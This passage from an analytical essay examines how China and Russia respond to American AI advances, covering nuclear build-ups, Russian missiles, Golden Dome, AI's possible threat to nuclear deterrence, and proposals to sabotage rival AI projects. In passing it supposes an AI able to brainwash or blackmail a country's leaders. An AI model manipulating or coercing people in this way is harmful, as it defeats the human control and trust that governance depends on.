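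Much of the other official commentary targeted Anthropic. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticised the company for urging Washington to slow China's development. In September, the foreign ministry rejected a similar call from Anthropic's chief executive, as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes an account linked to state television calling for a clear line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition". These statements object to American efforts to hold China back, but do not claim that Beijing must arm because American AI is better.

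In June PLA Daily warned about AI models that tell users what they want to hear, a problem Liu covers in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (2026). In October the newspaper called AI the strategic high ground of military competition, but its commentary *军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms", 2026) argues that better technology does not automatically make an army stronger. Muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only when combined with new organisation and tactics. Paul Scharre makes much the same argument about adoption. PLA Daily has reason to reassure its readers, but officers who accept this view will not panic over a new American model.

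On 30 July, Xi told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, that the PLA should make greater use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system", as Varma reports in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (2026). He said this nearly four months after the Mythos announcement, but he had already called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces at the party congress in October 2022. The order therefore continued an existing policy, and the word "gradually" does not suggest a crash programme.

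The best evidence that China is arming in response to Mythos is an article from a trade website, ChinaTechNews. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes security companies and leading state universities as building both defensive and offensive capabilities because of Mythos. The claim is plausible, since defending a network takes similar skills to attacking one. But it rests on a single weak source, and Western governments had accused China of extensive hacking long before Mythos existed.

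### The nuclear build-up

China is also building nuclear weapons faster than any other country. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that it has 620 warheads (Choi, 2026, *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600, with more in production. China had about 290 in 2019, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

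Beijing denies that it is racing. In its November 2025 arms control white paper, it promises to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires. Some American officials and analysts believe that China wants to match the United States in number of weapons, coerce its neighbours, or be able to fight a limited nuclear war.

Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese-language sources to argue that the size of China's nuclear force has always depended on which country Beijing considers its main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. China stopped expanding its force once it could retaliate against Soviet cities, even though it had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which was then close to being an ally. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016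 they decided how large an expanded force would be.

According to Zhang, they worried most about counterforce and missile defence. If an American first strike destroyed nine in every ten Chinese missiles, a force of 20 would have two left, which American defences might shoot down. A force of 320 would have 32 left, too many for the United States to be sure of stopping. Since 2020 China has built some 320 silos for intercontinental missiles, and the Pentagon says it has begun to build the means to launch them on warning of an attack.

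Zhang's account explains the timing of China's nuclear build-up better than AI does. Beijing settled the scale of the build-up in about 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. That was before the national AI plan and six years before ChatGPT. Researchers had found the new silo fields in satellite photographs by the summer of 2021, also before ChatGPT. However, Chinese documents may make the government look more defensive than it is, and a force built for retaliation could also help China to coerce others.

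China began building silos for its new missiles before the American chip controls and the release of ChatGPT, so the timing of its warhead growth alone is misleading as evidence of a response to American AI. The Stockholm institute's estimate of China's warheads rose from 350 in January 2022 to 600 in January 2025, with the fastest growth coming around and after those two events. The estimate rose by only 20 in the following year, while American AI kept improving.

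No Chinese official is known to have cited the American lead in AI as a reason for the build-up, and Zhang's summary of its causes does not mention AI. AI could become a cause in future, because Zhang expects the final size of the force to depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce weapons that the United States builds, and AI might improve both.

### How much of the response is weapons

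Since 2017 China has responded to American AI mainly by copying it, building its own models and chips and training its own engineers. It has also tried to obtain American chips and learn from American models, and it has been willing to negotiate. China has restricted exports of metals too, which does not fit any of the usual options for a frightened rival because it puts pressure on the United States without a weapon. In purely military matters China has preferred to offset American strengths, as it did after the Gulf War.

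China's official defence budget grew by 7.1 per cent in 2022 and by 7.2 per cent in each of the next three years. That is fast, but below the 10 per cent that Scharre's test requires. Growth might have sped up after 2022 if the American lead in AI had set off a large build-up, but the rate barely changed. However, the published budget leaves out some military spending, and China could have moved money from older weapons to AI without changing the total.

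The evidence that China built weapons in response is therefore strong for the Gulf War, when the United States used its new technology in battle, and moderate for the Third Offset. It is weak for civilian AI, including AlphaGo and Mythos. That judgement could change, since the missile China built to counter American aircraft carriers took well over a decade to appear and the chip controls are only four years old. A response to Mythos could come sooner and be harder to see. China would probably respond to a hacking tool with hacking tools of its own, which it can build in secret because they don't need visible facilities such as missile silos.

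## How Russia has responded to American advances

Russia has responded to American technology mostly with missiles and drones. It cannot build AI models as good as China's, let alone America's, but it has about as many nuclear weapons as the United States and has been fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine since February 2022.

### Russia's place in AI

Russia's official targets support Charles Ferguson's low opinion of the country's position in AI. The version of the national AI strategy that Vladimir Putin signed in February 2024 aimed to raise the combined power of the country's supercomputers from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to 1 exaflop in 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). Russian organisations were to increase their yearly spending on adopting AI from 123 billion roubles to 850 billion. At the exchange rate of June 2026, that target is worth about $11.6 billion,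 compared with the $650 billion that the four biggest American cloud companies planned to spend in 2026. The two figures measure different things, but adjusting for that would not close the gap.

In 2021 the search company Yandex used 1,592 Nvidia chips to build Chervonenkis, long the fastest Russian machine on the public list of supercomputers. Three years later, Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 faster chips. Sanctions have barred Russia from buying such chips since 2022. It still gets some through smugglers, and its armed forces may own machines that aren't on any list, so its real computing power is uncertain.

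Russian developers have drawn on Chinese work. In November 2025, the state-controlled bank Sberbank released a model with 702 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), using a design that DeepSeek had published. Yandex used an Alibaba model as the starting point for training one of its 2025 models. Around the start of 2025, Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI.

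Putin's latest plans are also mainly industrial. At a Moscow conference on 26 November 2026, he proposed extending the national strategy to 2036 and set priorities for introducing Russian models, the newspaper Izvestia (2026) reports.

### "The ruler of the world"

On 1 September 2017, Putin told Russian schoolchildren that AI was the future of all humankind and that whoever led in it "will become the ruler of the world", a line that TRENDS's *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry* calls famous. He also said that nobody should have a monopoly, and that if Russia became the leader it would share its knowledge, as it did with nuclear technology. The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* cites the "ruler of the world" line as a sign of clear intentions but leaves out the promise to share.

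The remark shows that Putin took AI seriously five years before ChatGPT, but what followed was modest. Russia's first national AI strategy came two years later, in October 2019, and dealt mostly with research, training and business. Russia had already set its main military target for robots before the remark. In 2014, according to The New York Times, military planners aimed to make 30 per cent of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. An unmanned armoured vehicle that Russia tested in Syria in 2018 lost its signal and missed targets.

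Six months after his remark about AI, Putin did present a set of alarming new weapons, but he justified them by American missile defences.

### The weapons of 2018

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 kept American and Soviet missile defences too small to stop a retaliatory strike. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave it. Putin called this a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. When the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia renounced START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Keeping such missiles was a cheap way to counter missile defences, because a missile with ten warheads gives the defender ten targets to hit, and more if it also releases decoys.

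On 1 March 2018, 17 days before a presidential election, Putin used his annual address to show off expensive weapons that he said the United States could not intercept. He claimed they would restore the deterrent that Russia had lost when Washington left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (Cole, 2026, *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*).

The United States bases its interceptors for long-range missiles in Alaska and California. They are designed to hit a warhead in space, where its path is predictable, and they mainly guard against missiles coming from the north. Each new Russian weapon avoids or overloads some part of this system or of the smaller defences that protect ships and bases.

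| Weapon | Intended way past the defences | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sarmat**, a heavy intercontinental missile | Carries 10 or more warheads, and has the range to approach over the South Pole | Two successful tests and several failures; may be entering service |
| **Avangard**, a gliding warhead | Manoeuvres in the atmosphere, so its path is hard to predict | In service, according to Russia; outsiders have not verified its speed or readiness |
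| **Burevestnik**, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Flies low for thousands of miles and can arrive from any direction | One apparently successful long flight, in October 2025 |
| **Poseidon**, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Travels under water, where missile defences cannot reach it | Test in October 2025; true status unknown |
| **Kinzhal**, a missile launched from aircraft | Flies too fast for regional defences | In use against Ukraine, which says it has shot some down |
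| **Zircon**, a missile launched from ships and submarines | As Kinzhal, mainly against ships | In use against Ukraine since February 2024 |

Cole counts Zircon among the six weapons Putin announced in his 2018 speech, but Putin did not announce it until 2019. The sixth weapon in the 2018 speech was a laser.

Burevestnik proved hard to develop. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, counts at least 13 tests since 2016 with only two partial successes, and an explosion during a test in 2019 killed five people. In November 2025 Putin gave awards to the scientists behind Burevestnik and Poseidon and announced that both weapons were ready to deploy, though there is little independent evidence that they are.

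The Sarmat missile matters more to Russia's ability to retaliate, and it is years late. The government awarded the contract in 2011, and officials once hoped to deploy the missile between 2018 and 2020. It flew successfully in April 2022, but an explosion destroyed a test silo in September 2024, and the second successful flight came only in May 2026. *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026) describes an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies of pictures taken that June at Uzhur, in Siberia. They show a loading vehicle, its platform raised and empty, beside a silo, and a crane of a kind that Russia has used to install warheads, but they don't show the missile itself.

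If Russia has deployed Sarmat, it has done so with little evidence that the missile works. Russia has previously put intercontinental missiles into service after three successful launches. The Arms Control Association's *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM* reports that the Soviet Union flew the last version of its old heavy missile successfully 20 times before putting it into service. After the May test, Russian officials promised a first regiment by the end of 2026 (Janes, 2026). Moscow could meet that deadline by handing the missiles to the armed forces while the designers were still working on them, as the Soviet Union often did.

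### Fear, prestige or industry

Russia had little to fear from the missile defences the United States had in 2018. These included 44 long-range interceptors. If the United States fired four at each warhead to be fairly sure of a hit, it could stop 11 warheads. Two Sarmat missiles with ten warheads each would carry 20, and the arms treaty then in force allowed Russia 1,550 deployed warheads.

Russia could reply that it was planning for American missile defences that did not exist yet. The Sarmat missile has taken 15 years, so its designers had to guess in 2011 what defences the United States would have in the late 2020s. Their worry about those future defences looks more reasonable now that the United States plans a much larger system.

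In March 2013, the United States cancelled the last phase of its missile defence plan for Europe. Russia had opposed that phase most strongly because it might have been able to intercept Russian long-range missiles. Russia kept working on its new weapons after the cancellation, which suggests that fear of that phase may not have been its main reason for building them. This evidence is imperfect, because the United States went on building missile defence sites in Romania and Poland.

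Russia has persisted with Sarmat in large part for industrial reasons. Nikolai Sokov, an expert on Russian nuclear policy cited by the Arms Control Association, expected Moscow to continue after the 2024 explosion because the armed forces wanted to preserve competition between two missile design plants. Russia also needed to replace its old heavy missiles, which came from a factory in Dnipro, in what is now independent Ukraine. In *Upgrade Underway for Russian Silos to Receive New Sarmat ICBM*, the Federation of American Scientists expects 46 Sarmats in seven regiments, roughly the number of old missiles the same silos once held, so the deployment would renew the force without enlarging it.

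Habit and prestige have also shaped Russia's response. In *STRATDELA Special #19*, a newsletter on Russian strategic forces, 1dkv attributes the preference for huge liquid-fuelled missiles to tradition and points to the political capital that Moscow has invested in Sarmat. The 2018 speech was part of an election campaign and included animated films of the weapons in flight. Prestige seems especially important for Burevestnik and Poseidon. A government that only wanted to get its warheads past the defences could have bought decoys, as Soviet engineers proposed in the 1980s, for far less than the cost of a nuclear-powered missile.

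Fear of missile defence explains what the weapons do better than it explains how many Russia is buying or why it has put up with so many failures. It best explains Avangard, which revived a Soviet idea for beating missile defences. Fear probably also gave designers a good argument for projects they wanted to build anyway. An American lead in AI could give them another.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit to hit missiles soon after launch. In the order he cited the new kinds of delivery system that rivals had developed, and the weapons Russia presented in 2018 are the obvious examples. The United States had left a treaty, Russia had presented weapons to defeat American defences, and the United States was now planning bigger defences. As in an arms race, each side's weapons had become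 a reason for the other's.

Russian diplomats describe Golden Dome as an attack on Russia's security. In August 2026 Gennady Gatilov, the Russian envoy in Geneva, said it included offensive weapons despite its defensive label, according to the state news agency RIA (2026). On 21 October Konstantin Vorontsov, an arms control official in the foreign ministry, told the United Nations that the United States would soon put weapons in space. The state news site Vesti (2026) reports that he called the project proof of aggressive aims and cited a statement by the American air force secretary about having "orbital weapons".

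Russia could respond to such a system by adding missiles instead of building its own. Interceptors in orbit keep moving, so at any moment most of them are out of reach of a given launch site. Suppose the United States needs 1,000 interceptors in orbit to keep one within reach of a Russian missile base. If Russia launched ten missiles from that base at once, the United States would need about 10,000 to have one for each, and every further missile would require another 1,000. The ratio is invented, but it shows why adding missiles could be cheaper than stopping them.

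Attacking the satellites might be even cheaper. In November, Cole reported German intelligence warnings that Russia could deploy a nuclear weapon in space within two months, which the Kremlin denied. Detonating such a weapon in orbit could disable satellites over a wide area, including Russia's own. American officials had been warning about such a Russian project since February 2024, almost a year before Trump's order. Russia therefore did not start the project in response to Golden Dome, although Golden Dome gives it more reason to finish.

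Moscow has also left some room for diplomacy. According to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said in June that Washington had signalled interest in discussing nuclear stability. He added that no real dialogue was under way and that American policy towards Russia would have to change first. Vesti reports that he also said the hotlines and the agreements about missile launches and large exercises still worked, and that Russia did not intend to dismantle them.

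### Reactions to Mythos

Russia was much quieter about Anthropic's Mythos than about Golden Dome. *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, an April 2026 New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, reports that neither Moscow nor Beijing had made a major public statement. The most dramatic Russian reaction, also quoted in the article, came from a pro-Kremlin outlet that called the model "worse than a nuclear bomb".

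China's minister of state security later named Mythos as a threat, in September. No Russian official seems to have made a similar statement, so the phrase about the bomb is evidence of what a loyal editor thought would interest readers, but only weak evidence of what generals believed.

Other Russian publications did treat Mythos as a weapon that the United States might use. In June, Gertsen's *ИИ-модель Mythos взломала секретные системы АНБ за часы* (2026), published in the business magazine Profil, claimed that the model had broken into almost all the secret systems of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, within hours, and that the United States now used it in offensive operations. Two months later, Antipov (2026) wrote on a Russian security site, in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on networks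 in Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. Even if these stories are wrong, a Russian official who believes them has reason to see an American commercial product as part of an attack.

Russia would probably respond with better defences and more hacking. It has long experience of cyberattacks, which cost far less than missiles and do not require the best AI models. As in China, this work would be secret, so official silence does not mean that Russia has done nothing.

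Another response was to focus on access to American models. In June 2026, after the American government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Kodachigov (2026) argued in Izvestia that the restrictions would encourage other countries to develop their own AI. Putin's call in November for Russian models fits that argument, although he had been promoting them for years.

Some Russians do not believe in the threat at all. Titov (2026), in the nationalist newspaper Zavtra, tells readers to treat all news about AI as advertising, including American warnings that a model is too dangerous to release. The article is a rant with antisemitic jokes, and it is weak evidence of official thinking. But it does show that even people deeply hostile to the United States can disbelieve American claims about AI, whereas nobody in Moscow could dismiss a field of missile interceptors in the same way.

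### Drones and the war in Ukraine

Russia is adding AI to its weapons fastest in Ukraine. People originally piloted its Lancet drone, a flying bomb that circles before striking a target. The New York Times reports that newer versions have autonomous targeting features, and two American officials told the newspaper that Russia was building Lancets that could pick their own targets.

Russia's interest in AI-guided drones owes more to jamming on the battlefield than to American advances in AI. A small attack drone depends on a radio link to its pilot, and jammers can cut that link as the drone nears its target. Software that locks on to a tank lets the drone finish the attack alone. From 2024 Russia also adopted drones that avoid jamming without AI, by unwinding a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Its army would have wanted drones that worked despite jamming even if American models had stopped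 improving in 2022.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that Russia's total military spending rose by 38 per cent after inflation in 2024, to $149 billion. That is far above the 10 per cent in Scharre's test for an arms race. But most of the increase went to the war, so Russian spending would correlate with American progress in AI even though that progress caused little of the increase.

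American AI still affects Russia indirectly, because Ukraine uses it. The New York Times reports that Ukraine has begun to share its battlefield data with the American company Palantir and others, so that they can train their systems to fight better. If those systems help Ukraine destroy more Russian equipment, Russia will face the American lead in combat, where it is hardest to ignore. In the war in Iran, an American system that included Claude helped generate thousands of targets in the opening weeks. Moscow has watched both wars, and either could persuade its officers that they need similar systems.

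China supplies much of what Russia lacks. In October 2024 the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies over the Garpiya, a long-range attack drone that Russia developed and produced with Chinese help. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a drone Russia was using against Ukraine that searches for targets with AI. It contained a small Chinese computer built around a chip from the American company Nvidia.

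China benefits in return from the exchange of military knowledge that Kempkey and colleagues describe, because Russia has recent combat experience that Chinese forces lack. American export controls and sanctions have pushed the two countries together, but even without these measures Russia would need parts and China would want to learn from the war.

Displays of new weapons can also prompt a response, even from the United States, which leads in AI models. In September 2025 Putin stood beside Xi Jinping at a parade in Beijing where China showed drones designed to fly with fighter jets. According to The New York Times, Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme was behind China's, and that Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones. They pressed American companies to speed up, and Anduril started producing a similar aircraft three months early.

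### What Moscow would do about a wider lead

If the American lead in AI grew, Russia would be unlikely to respond with a crash programme to build frontier models, because it lacks the chips and the war takes priority for funding. It could use Chinese models and keep improving its drones and its hacking. It would most plausibly rely more on its nuclear weapons to protect itself against an American military advantage.

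Russia can respond to American advances most quickly by changing what it threatens. In November 2024 Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine that allows a nuclear response to some conventional attacks, including a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the Russian border. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, went further in a November 2026 law journal article quoted by Cole. He wrote that heavy use of non-nuclear weapons that cause catastrophes could make a preventive nuclear attack possible. Medvedev threatens the West so often that a single article from him means little. But his argument would suit a country that expected to lose to better conventional forces, whether AI or something else made them better.

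A new doctrine costs almost nothing and adds no weapons, so adopting one would not count as an arms race. It might be more dangerous than an arms race, because Russia would be preparing to use nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Unlike the United States and China, Russia has not committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Russia could also enlarge its deployed force fairly quickly. New START, the last treaty limiting long-range American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and Russia has stored warheads that it could add to missiles already in service. New types of missile would take much longer, as Sarmat shows. So a build-up in the next few years would probably involve putting stored warheads on existing missiles, and the public might not learn of it for some time.

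Better American chatbots alone would probably not push Russia into an arms race, since it has so far responded to them with plans for its own models. An arms race would be more likely if Moscow came to believe that AI made the Golden Dome missile shield work, or helped American forces find Russian missiles and submarines. Russia might act on that belief without waiting for proof, since it has already spent more than two decades and a great deal of money preparing for a missile shield that could stop only a handful of its warheads.

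## Whether an AI lead could undo a rival's nuclear deterrent

Russia and China can each destroy American cities without first defeating the American armed forces. An American lead in AI would threaten their survival most directly if it took that ability away. To do that, the United States would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before launch, shoot down the ones that survived, or stop the order to fire from getting through.

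*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country subdue its rivals with better drones or cyberweapons but leave their nuclear deterrent intact. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrent as well. The paper's examples of technologies that might create a monopoly include ways to find every mobile launcher and hidden submarine, and a missile defence that stops all retaliation. It presents these as possibilities and does not explain how anyone would build them.

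### Finding mobile missiles

Silos can't move, and satellites have photographed them. Russia and China therefore also carry missiles on heavy trucks, which can move before an attack arrives. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents. In that time a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could go 20 kilometres in any direction the roads allow, so it could be anywhere in an area of up to about 1,250 square kilometres. The attacker would have to overcome this uncertainty for all the trucks at once, because any that escaped could fire back.

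AI would help most with finding the launchers. Satellites and other sensors collect far more pictures and signals than people can examine. Software could examine them all, combine them (called sensor fusion) to estimate where each launcher is, and learn how the crews usually behave.

But software can't find a mobile launcher that no sensor has detected. A country can hide its launchers in tunnels and send out decoys. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon describes a general who chooses a line of attack by tossing coins in private. No AI could predict the choice, at least until the order went out, and a launcher crew could choose its route the same way. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining sensor data on this scale may be beyond any computer, however powerful.

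AI can also help the side that is hiding. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Burdette (2026) advises the American armed forces to use AI for deception. Russian and Chinese crews could do the same.

### A hundred launchers

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. For an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.3 per cent chance of destroying each one.

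In practice the failures would be correlated, because the same tracking software would guide every shot. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the software works well and the attack destroys each launcher with a probability of 0.99. In the other 10 per cent of cases, decoys fool the software and the probability falls to 0.59. The overall average is still 0.95, but the chance of destroying every launcher is now about 33 per cent, and there is a 10 per cent chance that around 41 launchers survive.

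| How the attack can fail | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| Each shot fails independently | 5 | 0.6% |
| Shared software works well or badly, as above | 5 | 33% |
| Shared software destroys everything or nothing | 5 | 95% |

The average number of survivors is therefore a poor guide to whether a deterrent is safe. Correlated failures make an attack more likely either to succeed completely or to fail disastrously. A cautious defender would worry about the one-in-three chance of losing every launcher, even though a cautious attacker would worry about the 41 that could survive.

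Correlation also affects which weapons a frightened country should buy. If it doubles its launchers to 200, the chance of losing them all is less than 0.01 per cent if the failures are independent, but 12 per cent if the attacker has the shared software in the second row. Adding a different kind of weapon helps more. If the country keeps its 100 launchers and has four submarines at sea, each with an even chance of being sunk, the chance of losing everything falls from 33 to about 2 per cent. This assumes that the attacker's success against the submarines is independent of its success against the launchers.

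### Finding submarines

Submarines are hard to find because light and radio waves don't travel far through seawater, so navies mostly listen for them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, accept that AI may greatly improve detection, but point out that physics limits how much engine noise and other usable information gets through churning water. An AI could pick out a faint pattern in the recordings of many underwater microphones, but not a sound that had faded before reaching any of them. To pick up such sounds, the attacker would need far more microphones or underwater drones, and installing them would take time and might give the rival some warning.

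Fearon passes on a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the vessels that hunt them. Moving a submarine force inland would be slow and expensive, so a country that expected to need lake-based submarines would have to start before it knew whether the threat was real.

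### Stopping the missiles that survive

A missile defence could make a first strike much more likely to succeed, even if neither the attack nor the defence were close to perfect. In the earlier example of 100 launchers, with one warhead each and independent failures, adding a defence that stops four out of five surviving warheads leaves each launcher with only a 1 per cent chance of surviving the attack and getting its warhead through. The chance that no warhead arrives rises from 0.6 per cent to about 37 per cent.

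AI could help a defence tell warheads from decoys and assign interceptors in the few minutes available, but it could not by itself supply more interceptors or make them faster. Fearon thinks a perfect defence faces even greater physical and engineering obstacles than a perfect first strike, because the other side has so many ways around it, such as gliding warheads, decoys and weapons that travel part of the way in orbit. If better decoys left the defence in the example stopping only one warhead in five, the chance that none arrived would fall back to less than 2 per cent.

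Fearon expects a near-perfect missile shield to push rivals towards other ways of delivering nuclear weapons, such as underwater drones. Russia's Poseidon is an early example.

### Cutting off the order to fire

An attacker might also try to disable the sensors, computers and radio links a government uses to order its forces to fire. Rivals have some reason to fear this because AI is already good at hacking. Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Nuclear Bomb*, reports that within a day the AI model Mythos found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system popular for high-security servers.

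However, Krishnan is concerned with water companies and hospitals, and breaking into a server on the internet is very different from reaching a nuclear command system. Those systems are already "air-gapped" (disconnected from outside networks) to a significant degree, and Fearon expects governments to separate them more rigorously if the threat grows. Some links have to use radio, but he thinks strong encryption and printed tables of random codes could protect them. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons themselves use old technology and are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly.

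Even a successful disruption would probably be temporary. To remove the threat for good, the attacker would still have to find the trucks and submarines and destroy the weapons before their owner restored the links.

Governments may create new weaknesses by using AI in their own nuclear command and control systems. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that the two are becoming more and more entwined. If software interprets warnings, an enemy can try to deceive it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "fog of war machine" that would produce elaborate deceptions. A government that could not trust its warning systems might respond too late to a real attack, or respond to one that was not happening.

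### Would countermeasures be enough?

Fearon concludes that even superintelligence is unlikely to free a country from the danger of nuclear retaliation. A disarming attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it against the real enemy. An AI could run simulations, but they would rest on assumptions it could not check. If an adviser told the president that the attack had a 95 per cent chance of success, neither of them would know whether that estimate was reliable.

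Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but whose small nuclear arsenal makes it very dangerous to invade. He compares war between countries without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. By this reasoning, China might still hold its own against a United States with much better AI in a conflict over Taiwan.

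He admits one exception, an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He doesn't know what anyone could do about that, though he isn't sure nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in that world.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could undermine mutual deterrence, and describes how a successful counterforce attack, aimed at the enemy's nuclear forces, could start and end a great-power war within hours. Goldstein and Salib report that Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They are unsure whether he is right. In a podcast episode (Rodriguez, 2026), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, but they think a country that did escape it could become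 unrivalled in its power to coerce others.

Fearon has the stronger argument about Russia, because Russia's nuclear force is large and varied. He is less convincing about smaller forces, and about the time between an American breakthrough and a rival's response. New software might improve the use of existing satellites within months, while building a new submarine takes years. Spying could shorten the delay, and Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think it would make any advantage short-lived. But a government that relied on spying might not survive if its spies failed.

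Fearon's argument is also a poor reason to dismiss a reverse Sputnik, because the countermeasures that would preserve deterrence are part of how rivals would respond to the American lead. They include weapons, such as extra missiles and hypersonic warheads, as well as decoys, air gaps and printed codes. Fearon warns that countries may restore their deterrents through expensive and dangerous arms racing.

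A secure deterrent does not protect everything a country cares about. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. Similarly, Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons might not stop a United States with superior AI from winning a proxy war. Moscow and Beijing would then have a reason to buy more conventional weapons even if they were sure they could retaliate against a nuclear attack.

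### When belief is enough

A government may respond to a threat that probably does not exist. Suppose Chinese planners are 90 per cent sure that an American attack would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of their 100 launchers. They also see a 10 per cent chance that a secret AI system has raised that figure to 99.9 per cent, which would give the United States about a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100. The overall chance of losing every launcher is then nearly 10 per cent, almost all of it due to the possible AI system, compared with 0.6 per cent if the planners were sure that no such system existed.

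Russia and China could reduce the danger to their deterrents by building more warheads, as China has been doing for reasons that predate modern AI. Building warheads takes years, but launch procedures can change much faster. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground can plan to fire as soon as it detects an attack, before it knows whether the warning is real.

A government could also give up some of its control over its weapons. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that if AI-guided drones made assassination easier, the United States might let more people give the order. Other countries might follow the Soviet Union in setting up "dead hand" systems, perhaps ones that fired unless someone kept cancelling the launch. These measures would make a disarming attack less likely to succeed but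 an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* sets out a framework in which the risks that countries take with AI in their nuclear forces depend on both technological progress and their beliefs about it. A country that wrongly thought its rival was far ahead might therefore rush untested software into its warning systems.

Fearon doubts that a country would plan an attack out of the blue because it believed its first strike had improved. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to fire and so has a reason to fire first. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a country might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

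### Threatening the AI project instead

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to interfere with a dangerous AI project before the leader can finish it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country that sought AI dominance would have to assume that its rivals would disable its project. They would have reason to do so whether they expected the country to use its AI to dominate them or to lose control of it and endanger everyone.

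The threatened responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, in the worst case, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists by default, because data centres are hard to protect. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

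To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to agree not to fortify AI data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, and to make clear in advance how each would escalate. They also propose building the data centres far from cities and using inspections to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI service.

All this depends on the forecast, summarised in Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that great powers will fear for their security and survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and will use force to prevent it. A government that does not believe in superintelligence has no reason to threaten force to stop it.

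*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND assessment published soon after MAIM was proposed, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. A later RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats several of its objections.

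Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, because cyberattacks could be enough. But covert sabotage is a poor deterrent. The more an attack looks like an ordinary technical fault, the less the victim learns about what the rival is prepared to do. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, points out that secrecy also makes the saboteur harder to deter. A country can't easily threaten to punish an attacker it may never identify, whereas a large missile strike would be obvious.

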